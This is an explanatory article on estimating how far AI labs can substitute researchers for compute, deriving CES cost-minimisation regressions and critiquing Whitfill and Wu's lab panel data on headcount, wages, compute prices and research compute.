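# Estimating how far AI labs can substitute researchers for compute, from data on the labs themselves

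## What the elasticity measures and why it matters for AI research

Researchers at AI companies look for better algorithms, meaning better ways to design and train models, and test their ideas in experiments that run on large numbers of specialised chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input, such as researchers, can stand in for another, such as computing power. If σ is high for AI research, a company with plenty of researchers can get by on few experiments. If it is low, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do unless the company also gets more chips.

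Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. Most of the interest in σ comes from the question of what would happen to the pace of AI progress if research labor became practically unlimited while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The question arises because AI systems may at some point do the work of AI researchers. A company could then run a very large number of copies, and its supply of research labor would grow much faster than its supply of chips, which depends on factories, electricity and money.

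One possible answer is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve the algorithms, with no new hardware. This premise is more plausible than it used to be. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic already delegates a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems, although they cannot yet design and build a successor unaided.

### Why researchers need chips

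Research compute is the computing power a lab uses for experiments and other research. Training compute is the computing power it uses for the final training runs of the models it releases. Serving those models to users takes additional chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

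AI researchers tend to expect compute to limit their progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the research organization's interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. One of the main takeaways was that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Five people's guesses about an unprecedented situation are weak evidence, but some past advances support the same conclusion. In an article published by the research organization Epoch AI, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that researchers could not simply scale up the largest ones from small versions, but needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them.

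On the other hand, Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers with more time can design each experiment more carefully, choose better which ones to run, and learn more from small ones. Nobody seriously disputes that labor can replace some compute in this way, but people disagree about how much, which depends on the size of σ.

### The CES function

Whitfill and Wu use a formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which combines two inputs into one output:

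$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here K is research compute, L is research labor, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labor. "Constant" means σ has the same value at every mix of inputs. This is a strong assumption because it implies that a value measured with a few thousand human researchers would still hold with a million times as much labor.

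Formally, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labor rises when the price of labor relative to compute rises by one percent. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of chips, and a lab wants to produce the same research effort at the lowest cost. If σ = 0.5, the lab will raise its compute per researcher by only 0.5%, because chips are a poor replacement for researchers. If σ = 2, it will raise compute per researcher by 2%.

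Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula above is undefined because its exponents involve a division by zero, so a simpler formula, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, replaces it. Labor can still replace some compute when the two are complements, except at σ = 0, the case of perfect complements.

Many authors prefer to write the exponent inside the brackets as a single parameter, ρ (rho):

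$$\rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

A negative ρ means researchers and compute are complements, zero is the Cobb-Douglas case, and a positive ρ means they are substitutes. An estimate of ρ = -0.2 is equivalent to σ = 0.83.

### How much unlimited labor could achieve

We can use the formula to answer the question about unlimited researchers directly. We choose units so that today's compute and labor both equal 1, so today's research effort also equals 1. We then hold compute at 1 and let labor grow.

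If σ is below 1, the exponent on labor is negative, so the labor term inside the brackets shrinks as labor grows. At σ = 0.5, for example, the exponent is -1 and the term is (1-γ)/L, which a millionfold increase in labor cuts to a millionth of its size. In the limit only the compute term remains, and research effort approaches a ceiling:

$$F_{\max}=\gamma^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling on how far extra labor can raise research effort. The table shows the ceiling and the effect of the 900-fold increase from Forethought's interviews, with γ = 0.5 throughout.

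| σ | ρ | Research effort with 900 times the labor (today = 1) | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -9 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | -1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | -0.43 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | -0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.89 | -0.12 | 15 | about 325 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 240 | none |

Every row above the σ = 1 row in the table describes complements, but the ceilings range from an 8% improvement to a factor of several hundred. Knowing only that compute and labor are complements therefore narrows down the ceiling very little. The ceiling is also extremely sensitive to σ when σ is near 1. The row for 0.89 uses the unrounded value of 0.893, which comes from a variant in Whitfill and Wu's appendix that calculates compute prices differently. With σ at exactly 0.89, the ceiling would be about 273. An estimate of σ in that region would have to be very precise to be useful for estimating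 the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight γ. At σ = 0.83, moving γ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and moving it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 6. Labs' budgets offer a rough way to estimate γ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimises its costs, the share of its budget spent on an input equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of that input. At today's mix, in the units above, that gain is γ for compute, so γ should be roughly compute's share of the research budget if labs do minimise their costs.

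In Whitfill and Wu's model, the pace of progress depends on research effort, F, raised to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1, which allows for the waste that comes from many researchers working in parallel. If λ were 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on research effort would limit the pace to less than 6 at any given level of algorithms. A high ceiling is not enough for an explosion, which also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

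The formula also gives an odd result on the substitutes side of the table, where σ = 2 implies that a lab with no research compute would still produce a quarter of today's research effort. Hardly anyone believes that about machine learning. This is a good reason to distrust the formula at the extremes, but it doesn't prove that σ is below 1 at the mixes of researchers and compute that labs actually use.

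### A number from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu, people debating whether compute would stop a software intelligence explosion had no estimate of σ for AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that it would. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the argument in terms of complementary inputs. If research needs both thinking and experimental data, AI-driven acceleration lasts only until the lab has to get more chips. The article offers some indirect support: of the software fields Epoch compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as Epoch concedes, cannot show how hard they are to replace.

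The article borrowed a value for the missing parameter from research on US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, had used data on individual plants to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at about 0.7. Their estimate accounts both for plants changing their own mix of machines and workers and for production moving between plants with different mixes. The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 5 at γ = 0.5. Epoch AI concluded that an elasticity of 0.7 would make any software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

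Substitution is even harder within a single plant. *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) puts the plant-level elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5. If we take the analogy literally, an AI lab that automates its own research looks more like one plant than a whole sector, so the ceiling would be 2 or lower. This seems to me more a reason to doubt the analogy than a forecast about AI.

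Tom Davidson argued against the borrowed number in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (4 April 2025). He first restated the compute-bottleneck objection with the CES formula, treating its output as the pace of AI software progress. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from -1.2 to -0.15 (σ from 0.45 to 0.87), which he translated into top speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. For the manufacturing figure, he rounded ρ to -0.4 and got a top speed of 6 times today's pace.

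Davidson then listed reasons to expect a higher value in AI research, some of which concern the estimates themselves. The ratio of labor to capital in such studies often varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods also tend to produce higher estimates, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might need much less time for this than human managers do. The studies also compare only different numbers of workers, so they don't measure the effect of workers thinking faster or better.

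In his most direct argument, Davidson found it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could not speed up algorithmic progress even tenfold, which rules out any ρ below about -0.3. An AI lab can run smaller experiments or stop hopeless ones early, and a factory that makes washing machines has no obvious equivalent. His best guess put ρ between -0.2 and 0, so σ between 0.83 and 1, with a maximum speed-up of about 30-fold at the low end. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledged that a sceptic can simply accept a low maximum.

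He also argued that the choice of value within his range makes little difference early on, which is only partly true under the formula. With 900 times the labor, research effort is 10 at the bottom of his range and 30 at the top, so a year's progress takes either five weeks or twelve days. The gap is much larger with 100,000 times the labor, when research effort is about 20 at the bottom and about 316 at the top.

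### The first estimate from AI labs

Parker Whitfill, then at MIT, and Cheryl Wu, at Yale, set out to replace the manufacturing figure with one estimated from data on AI companies. They published the study as a forum post on 1 June 2025 and as a preprint on 31 July, which they revised on 16 August. The study lists MIT and Yale as its affiliations, though people sometimes credit it to Epoch AI. It uses Epoch's data for training compute and chip rental prices, and Whitfill and Wu later wrote with Philip Trammell, who works at Stanford and Epoch.

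Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the CES function to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. In the raw-compute version, research effort depends on researchers and total research compute. The frontier-experiments version divides research compute by the training compute of a frontier model, on the theory that bigger models need bigger experiments. The raw-compute version gives σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. The frontier-experiments version gives σ = -0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements.

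If the elasticity is 2.58, a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on what an unlimited number of AI researchers can add to research effort. If it is zero, they add nothing to today's effort, however many there are, until the lab can run more frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu have since called the findings inconclusive, in a 2026 paper with Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Whitfill and Cunningham also wrote a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and where Whitfill by then worked. They listed experiments among several possible bottlenecks on AI progress and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

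## Turning a lab's spending choices into an equation for the elasticity

The direct way to estimate σ would be to compare how much research labs produce with different mixes of researchers and compute. This is hard for frontier labs because outsiders can't observe what the research achieves. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs among the biggest unknowns in the field. (Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI performance.)

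Whitfill and Wu instead look at what labs buy. If labs minimise their costs, σ determines how much compute per researcher changes when relative prices change, so data on prices, headcounts and compute can be enough to estimate σ.

### How much research to do, and how to do it cheaply

In the model, a lab chooses its training compute, inference compute (the compute that runs finished models), research compute, and number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu split this decision into a dynamic choice and a static one.

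In the dynamic choice, the lab sets training compute, inference compute and total research effort, F̄. This choice plausibly depends on competitors, investors and what the lab expects to earn years later, all of which are hard to model. In the static choice, which is much simpler, the lab takes F̄ as given and picks the cheapest combination of researchers and research compute that delivers it.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the static choice alone, so they don't have to explain why a lab wanted more research in one year than in another. They also assume that AI systems did none of the cognitive work of research before 2025, which lets them replace labor, L, with the number of human researchers, H. They consider that assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

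### Deriving the raw-compute equation

Let w be the yearly cost of a researcher and r the cost of a unit of research compute. The static problem is

$$\min_{H,\,K_{res}}\; wH+rK_{res}\quad\text{such that}\quad F(K_{res},H)=\bar F$$

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on researchers must add exactly as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. If it added less, the lab could move a dollar from researchers to compute and get more research for the same money. Economists write this as two first-order conditions, in which μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort:

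$$w=\mu\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial H},\qquad r=\mu\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial K_{res}}$$

The derivatives on the right are the extra research effort from one more researcher and from one more unit of compute. For the CES function they are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial H}=(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{F}{H}\right)^{1/\sigma},\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial K_{res}}=\gamma\left(\frac{F}{K_{res}}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

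Now we divide the condition for researchers by the condition for compute. Both μ and F cancel:

$$\frac{w}{r}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{K_{res}}{H}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

This step removes the need for a measure of research output. The equation also leaves out the parameters that govern how research effort turns into better algorithms, such as the penalty for working in parallel, because they affect how much research a lab wants but not the cheapest way to produce it.

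Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{w}{r}=\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H}$$

and multiplying by σ and rearranging gives the equation for the raw-compute version:

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term contains no prices or quantities, so it is constant as long as γ is. If we plot the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of the relative price, w/r, the points should lie along a straight line with slope σ. A regression finds the slope that fits best.

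Suppose a researcher becomes ten times as expensive relative to a unit of compute. If the lab responds by raising compute per researcher 380-fold, σ is ln 380 / ln 10, or about 2.58, and spending on compute relative to wages rises 38-fold. If it raises compute per researcher only 1.26-fold, σ is ln 1.26 / ln 10, or about 0.1. Spending on compute relative to wages then falls to about an eighth of its former level, because the relative price of compute has fallen to a tenth and the lab buys only slightly more per researcher. At σ = 1, the split of the budget between compute and wages would not change.

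Taking logarithms also keeps some data errors from affecting the slope. Overstating every compute figure by a factor of five, for example, changes only the constant. Errors that grow or shrink over time are more serious because they can change the slope.

Real changes in how labs do research can also bias the estimate. The slope equals σ only if nothing else that affects compute per researcher moves together with the relative price. Whitfill and Wu give the example of an unobserved advance in the productivity of AI researchers, which could raise wages and also allow each researcher to make good use of more compute. The effect of the advance would then look like substitution in the regression. The estimate of σ would also be too high if γ changed because experiments became more important to AI research while compute became cheaper, since labs would have bought more compute per researcher even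 at the old prices. Giving each firm its own constant in the regression (firm fixed effects) allows γ to differ between firms but not to change over time.

### Deriving the frontier-experiments equation

In the raw-compute version, a given amount of research compute is worth as much to a lab whose best model is small as to a lab whose best model is thousands of times larger. The frontier-experiments version drops this assumption by replacing research compute in the CES function with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

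$$E=x\,\frac{K_{res}}{K_{tra}}$$

Here K_tra is training compute, so the fraction is the number of full-size training runs the lab could do with its research compute. Better algorithms leave this fraction unchanged, because they multiply the effective amount of research compute and training compute by the same factor.

The factor x, which is at least 1, reflects how far small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a lab's research compute equals its training compute and only full-size experiments are informative, x is 1 and the lab can run one experiment. If researchers can instead extrapolate accurately from experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale, x is 1,000 and the same compute is enough for 1,000 useful experiments.

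We can reuse the earlier derivation by working out what an experiment costs. Each one uses K_tra/x units of compute, so its price is rK_tra/x. Putting E in place of research compute and this price in place of r gives

$$\ln\frac{E}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w\,x}{r\,K_{tra}}+\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

We then replace ln E with ln x + ln K_res - ln K_tra and collect terms:

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H}=\left[\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-(1-\sigma)\ln x\right]+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln K_{tra}$$

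If x is constant, everything in the square brackets is constant, so Whitfill and Wu can estimate σ without knowing the value of x. The only change to the regression is an extra variable, ln K_tra, and they again take the coefficient on ln(w/r) as their estimate.

The coefficient 1-σ on training compute combines two opposite effects of larger frontier models on compute per researcher. When frontier models become ten times as large, each experiment needs ten times as much compute, which by itself would raise compute per researcher tenfold. But each experiment also costs ten times as much, so the lab runs fewer of them per researcher, and σ determines how many fewer.

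| σ | Experiments per researcher after a tenfold rise in training compute | Research compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | about a third as many | about 3 times as much |
| 1 | a tenth as many | unchanged |
| 2 | a hundredth as many | a tenth as much |

The table holds w, r and x fixed. At σ = 1 the two responses cancel, so training compute drops out and leaves the raw-compute equation.

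The derivation implies that the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln K_tra should add up to 1, which provides a check on the model. Whitfill and Wu do not impose this in their regression, and their results tables give only the coefficient on ln(w/r).

Suppose x isn't constant, because researchers get better at extrapolating as models grow. If x rises in proportion to training compute, useful experiments stay the same absolute size however big frontier models become. The x term then cancels the training-compute term, which again leaves the raw-compute equation. So the raw-compute equation corresponds to the case where small experiments never lose their value, and the frontier-experiments equation with a fixed x corresponds to the case where experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models.

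The truth could easily be in between. If x depends only on training compute but grows more slowly than it, the coefficient on ln(w/r) is still σ, although the two coefficients no longer add up to 1. The estimate of σ would be biased if x changed for some other reason while compute prices were falling, because it would include the effect of that change.

### Estimating the elasticity from research output

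The alternative is to relate the results of research directly to the researchers and compute that produced them. Economists have long done this for other kinds of R&D. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys this work and stresses that good measures of output are hard to choose. It lists the usual ones as patents and total factor productivity, which is roughly the part of economic output that the quantity of inputs doesn't explain. Neither measure seems to fit a company whose main discoveries are better ways to train models, many of which it keeps secret.

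A more natural measure for AI is how much algorithmic progress reduces the training time needed to match an older model. Cunningham and colleagues note that it cut the time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. They count a model as matching GPT-2 when it reaches the same prediction error that GPT-2 reached in its initial training, and they caution that a fuller measure would include what models can do after training. But this is one series for AI as a whole, and estimating σ would require many observations of progress by groups with different mixes of labor and compute.

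Some studies that use output don't estimate σ. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for example, relates AI progress to capital and to the number of people in AI research occupations, with exponents of α and 1-α. This is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which σ is assumed to be 1, so we can't learn from the results whether it is higher or lower.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tested the assumption using computer vision models published from 2012 to 2021. The models had been evaluated on one of two standard benchmarks, ImageNet for classifying images and MS COCO for detecting objects. The regressions use 96 image-classification models and 40 object-detection models, separately and then pooled.

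Their measure of output is the improvement of each model over the models that researchers at the time treated as the baseline. If P is the new model's accuracy and P₀ is the median accuracy of the baselines, the measure is

$$g=\ln\frac{P}{P_0}+\ln\frac{1-P_0}{1-P}$$

A model that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% scores about 0.27, mostly from removing a fifth of the errors. Going from 95% to 96% also removes a fifth of the errors and scores about 0.23, so the measure doesn't undervalue small gains near the top of the scale.

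For compute, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the number of operations in each model's final training run. For labor, they wanted to measure a research team's quality as well as its size. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to turn facts about a paper's authors, such as their publications, citations and institutions, into one number that predicts the paper's citations and the prestige of its venue. On papers held out from training, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in those outcomes, roughly four to five times as much as common proxies such as earlier citations. But it measures success in academic publishing, which is only loosely related to skill at improving algorithms.

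They started with a Cobb-Douglas function. In the pooled data, 1% more compute goes with a rate of progress about 0.15% to 0.18% higher, and 1% more human capital with a rate about 0.28% to 0.30% higher. They then dropped the assumption that σ is 1. The CES function is awkward to fit because σ sits in the exponents, so they used a translog function, an approximation that adds a squared term to the Cobb-Douglas equation:

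$$\ln g\approx a_t+b_S\ln S+b_C\ln C+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,b_S b_C\left(\ln S-\ln C\right)^2$$

S is human capital, C is compute, a_t is the state of technology in year t, and ρ is (σ-1)/σ as before. The squared term is largest for teams with a lopsided mix of inputs, such as a small team with a very large training run. These teams make less progress than the Cobb-Douglas function predicts if researchers and compute are complements, which makes ρ negative, and more if they are substitutes. The squared term disappears when σ = 1.

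To measure the uncertainty in σ, Besiroglu and colleagues bootstrapped six models (each of the two tasks and the pooled data, with and without a time trend), re-estimating σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data for each model. They describe the estimates as "very tightly clustered around unity", and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data. They show the spread only as density curves, with no table of values or confidence intervals. This is enough to justify a Cobb-Douglas function, which was their purpose, but it is less useful for predicting what unlimited research labor could do, because the ceiling on research effort is very sensitive to σ near 1.

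There are also two technical reasons not to rely on the exact estimate of σ. First, the translog approximation is most accurate near σ = 1 and gets worse further away, especially when the inputs are very unequal. Second, the estimated ρ depends on the units of human capital, S. Rescaling S leaves the coefficient on the squared term unchanged but changes b_S and b_C, and therefore the ρ calculated from them. Human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that the squared term is small is therefore more informative than any specific estimate of how far σ is from 1.

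This approach doesn't need price data, or teams that chose the cheapest mix of inputs. That helps when studying academic research, where a team may be stuck with whatever chips its university owns. Besiroglu and colleagues need to assume cost minimisation only to calculate the share of its budget that a research organisation should spend on compute, which they put at 29% to 44%. But they need a comparable measure of output for every observation. Whitfill and Wu don't need one, but they do need wages and compute prices, enough variation in the ratio between them, and labs that respond to that ratio by minimising costs.

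Omissions from the data can bias both approaches. A team with an unusually promising idea may get more compute because of it, and a regression on output would then overstate the effect of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues also had to exclude models whose compute they couldn't estimate because the developers reported too little. They suspect this exclusion biases the estimated return to compute upward, though probably not by much.

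I think the biggest limitation for the question of compute bottlenecks is that C covers only the final training run and leaves out the trial runs before it. This wouldn't distort the estimated returns if trial runs were always the same multiple of the final run, but Besiroglu and colleagues say they don't know whether larger models need proportionally more of them. Even with a constant multiple, a team in their data can score higher by training a bigger network with no new ideas, and this counts as technological progress, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's model research compute helps only by leading to better algorithms. A σ near 1 for the vision models therefore suggests that skilled researchers and large training runs can replace each other to a fair degree in reaching a given accuracy. Researchers might still find it much harder to do without experiments when looking for a better algorithm.

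## Building the panel of researchers, wages and compute

To estimate σ from what labs buy, Whitfill and Wu needed five numbers for each firm in each year: headcount, wage, price of compute, training compute and research compute. Labs publish few of these, so Whitfill and Wu pieced the data together from company accounts, commercial databases, job adverts and press reports. They converted all prices to 2023 dollars and filled the gaps with assumptions.

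| Firm | Years in the panel | Years with wages from the firm's own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2014 to 2024 | 2014 to 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2016 to 2024 | 2016 to 2018 |
| Anthropic | 2022 to 2024 | none |
| DeepSeek | 2023 to 2024 | none |

These years add up to 25 observations, but the main regressions use 27. The DeepMind-only regression has 11, as expected, while the regression on data from 2020 onward has 16 instead of the 15 that the listed years give. So the two extra observations belong to firms other than DeepMind, one from before 2020 and one from 2020 or later. Because the sample is so small, they make up 7% of it.

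### Headcount

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a company that sells data on private firms, and are available about once a year for each lab. They include everyone on the payroll, such as sales, operations and product staff, although the model is about researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers were a constant share of staff, in which case counting everyone would change only the constant in the regression.

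It is hard to believe that researchers stayed a constant share of staff at firms that began as research groups and now sell products to millions of people. Suppose researchers fell from 80% to 40% of a lab's staff while the relative price, w/r, rose tenfold. Compute per researcher would then have grown by a factor twice as large as compute per employee, and the raw-compute version would understate σ by ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30.

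A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist, a problem Besiroglu and colleagues avoided by measuring human capital. The totals are uncertain too. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms have estimated OpenAI's headcount at about twice the figure in press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* describes a public alternative to commercial databases. The hub tracks staff, revenue, funding and compute spending at the main frontier developers.

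### Wages

For 13 firm-years, Whitfill and Wu calculated the average wage by dividing the firm's total spending on staff, from its financial statements, by its headcount. They consider these their most reliable wage figures. For the other firm-years, they looked for the salary of a "level III" research scientist at the firm in job postings, news reports, the salary websites Glassdoor and levels.fyi, H1B Grader (which compiles salaries from US visa records) and the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin. They assumed that salary makes up 40% of total compensation, so they multiplied it by 2.5.

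Whitfill and Wu say an error in the assumed 40% share doesn't matter as long as the true share is constant over time. This is correct for Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose wages all come from salary listings. But OpenAI's wages switch from accounts to listings in 2019, and DeepMind's switch in 2024. If the true share is 60%, every wage figure after the switch is 1.5 times what it should be, and firm fixed effects can't remove an error that starts partway through a firm's series. The switch also replaces the average cost of all staff with the pay of one grade of researcher.

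Even so, wages are probably not the weakest part of the panel. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so most of the movement in w/r comes from the price of compute.

### The price of compute

Whitfill and Wu took the price of compute from Epoch's data on what cloud companies charge to rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. They matched each lab to its cloud provider, for example OpenAI to Microsoft Azure. Newer chips do more work per hour, so Whitfill and Wu calculated the price per FLOP (floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic) by dividing a chip's hourly rent by the number of FLOP it can do in an hour.

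This requires knowing which chips a lab was using. Whitfill and Wu assumed, for example, that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and the faster H100 in 2024, and they acknowledge that the mix in each year involves guesswork. If they dated a switch to faster chips too early, compute would look cheaper than it was in the years between the assumed switch and the real one.

Labs also buy many chips outright. In a competitive market, the cost of owning a chip, spread over its life, should match the rent. Whitfill and Wu concede that the market isn't competitive, because Nvidia's share is so large, but they cite an Epoch study in which ownership-based and rental-based costs were fairly similar. The rental price seems least suitable for DeepMind, which belongs to Google and accounts for 11 of the 27 observations. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Josh You* page, Google was the largest single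 owner of AI compute at the end of 2025, mainly through TPUs, chips it designs itself. DeepMind's cost for a TPU could be quite different from the price a cloud customer pays for a GPU.

Errors in the price of compute can change the conclusion. Calculating that price differently lowers the raw-compute σ from 2.58 to 0.89.

### Training compute

For training compute, Whitfill and Wu used Epoch's database of notable AI models, which includes estimates of the FLOP used to train each one. They added up these estimates for each firm in each year. If a firm released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's total.

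The sums leave out models that a lab trained but never released, and released models with no compute estimate in the database. The timing is also rough because a lab pays for a training run months before it releases the model. When a total is repeated from the year before, it shows no growth, even though the lab may have been training something much larger. The growth then appears all at once in the year of the next release. Over a long series this mostly adds noise, but it can also make the last figure in the panel too low, because there is no later year in which the missing growth can appear.

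### Research compute

Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every firm in every year. Their only data on research compute was a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

The panel's figures for research compute are the training compute of released models divided by three, so they add no independent information. The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 therefore measures how training compute per employee changed with relative prices. That equals σ only if research compute and training compute grew at the same rate. Whitfill and Wu call the divide-by-three rule a significant limitation and the coarsest part of their data. They warn that it could distort the frontier-experiments version most, because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant.

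### OpenAI in 2024 as a worked example

We can reconstruct one row of the panel to see how these rules fit together. OpenAI's training compute in this period totals roughly $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP. An H100 can do up to $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, or $3.6\times10^{18}$ per hour, and typically rents for $2 an hour.

We can calculate the wage from OpenAI's spending on salaries in 2024, which was $700 million according to The Information, as cited by Whitfill. If OpenAI had 2,000 employees, a round number for illustration, the average salary would be $350,000.

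| Variable | Rule | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Sum over the year's models | $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | $1.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Headcount | All staff | 2,000 (illustrative) |
| Wage, w | Salary divided by 0.4 | $875,000 (illustrative) |
| Price of compute, r | Hourly rent divided by FLOP per hour | $1 for $1.8\times10^{18}$ FLOP |
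| Research compute per employee | | $6.7\times10^{21}$ FLOP |
| Relative price, w/r | | $1.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP |

The raw-compute regression uses the logarithms of the last two rows. The relative price is the amount of compute a lab could rent for the yearly cost of one employee. Research compute per employee is about 0.4% of that amount, so these figures imply that OpenAI spent about 250 times as much on staff as on research compute.

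The row's figure of $1.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP for research compute can't be right. A commenter on the forum version of the study calculated that this much compute would cost about $30 million, while OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The $30 million figure fits chips running at about a quarter of their top speed, which is realistic for AI training. At top speed, the cost would be about $7.5 million. At a quarter of top speed, 1,700 H100s could do all of the row's research compute within a year.

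The commenter was also puzzled by the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training compute in 2024. That would have paid for training about 50 models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. The commenter suspected that much of the spending counted as training had gone to experiments.

### When an error in research compute drops out

Wu first answered the objection on Twitter, and Whitfill then wrote out the argument in full. Suppose true research compute is q times the figure in the panel. The raw-compute equation holds for the true amount:

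$$\ln\frac{qK_{res}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Moving ln q to the right-hand side gives an equation for the figure in the panel:

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\left[\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\ln q\right]$$

If q is constant, the bracket is constant and the slope is still σ, however large q is. Firm fixed effects also allow q to differ between firms, and q can change from year to year as long as the changes are uncorrelated with w/r. Whitfill added that the objection should still make people less certain of the estimates, because much is unclear about how labs measure research and training compute.

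The reply is correct, but its condition is demanding. The relative price mostly rises over time, because compute keeps getting cheaper, so any steady trend in q is related to it. If q grows by a factor of b while w/r grows by a factor of a, the regression gives

$$\sigma_{measured}=\sigma-\frac{\ln b}{\ln a}$$

Suppose w/r rises tenfold (a = 10) while true research compute grows by a factor three times as large as the panel shows (b = 3). The regression then understates σ by ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48.

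| Change in q for each tenfold rise in w/r | True σ if the regression gives 2.58 | True σ if the regression gives 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | 2.10 | 0.41 |
| None | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| Triples | 3.06 | 1.37 |

An error of this size wouldn't change the main raw-compute result from substitutes to complements. For the true σ to be 1 when the regression gives 2.58, q would have to fall by a factor of 38 for each tenfold rise in w/r. The variant with σ = 0.89 is much more fragile, since tripling q is enough to move it from complements to substitutes.

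### Later evidence on the one-third rule

In October 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI published a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, which shows how much OpenAI's accounting categories differ from those in Whitfill and Wu's model. The figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They are $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years.

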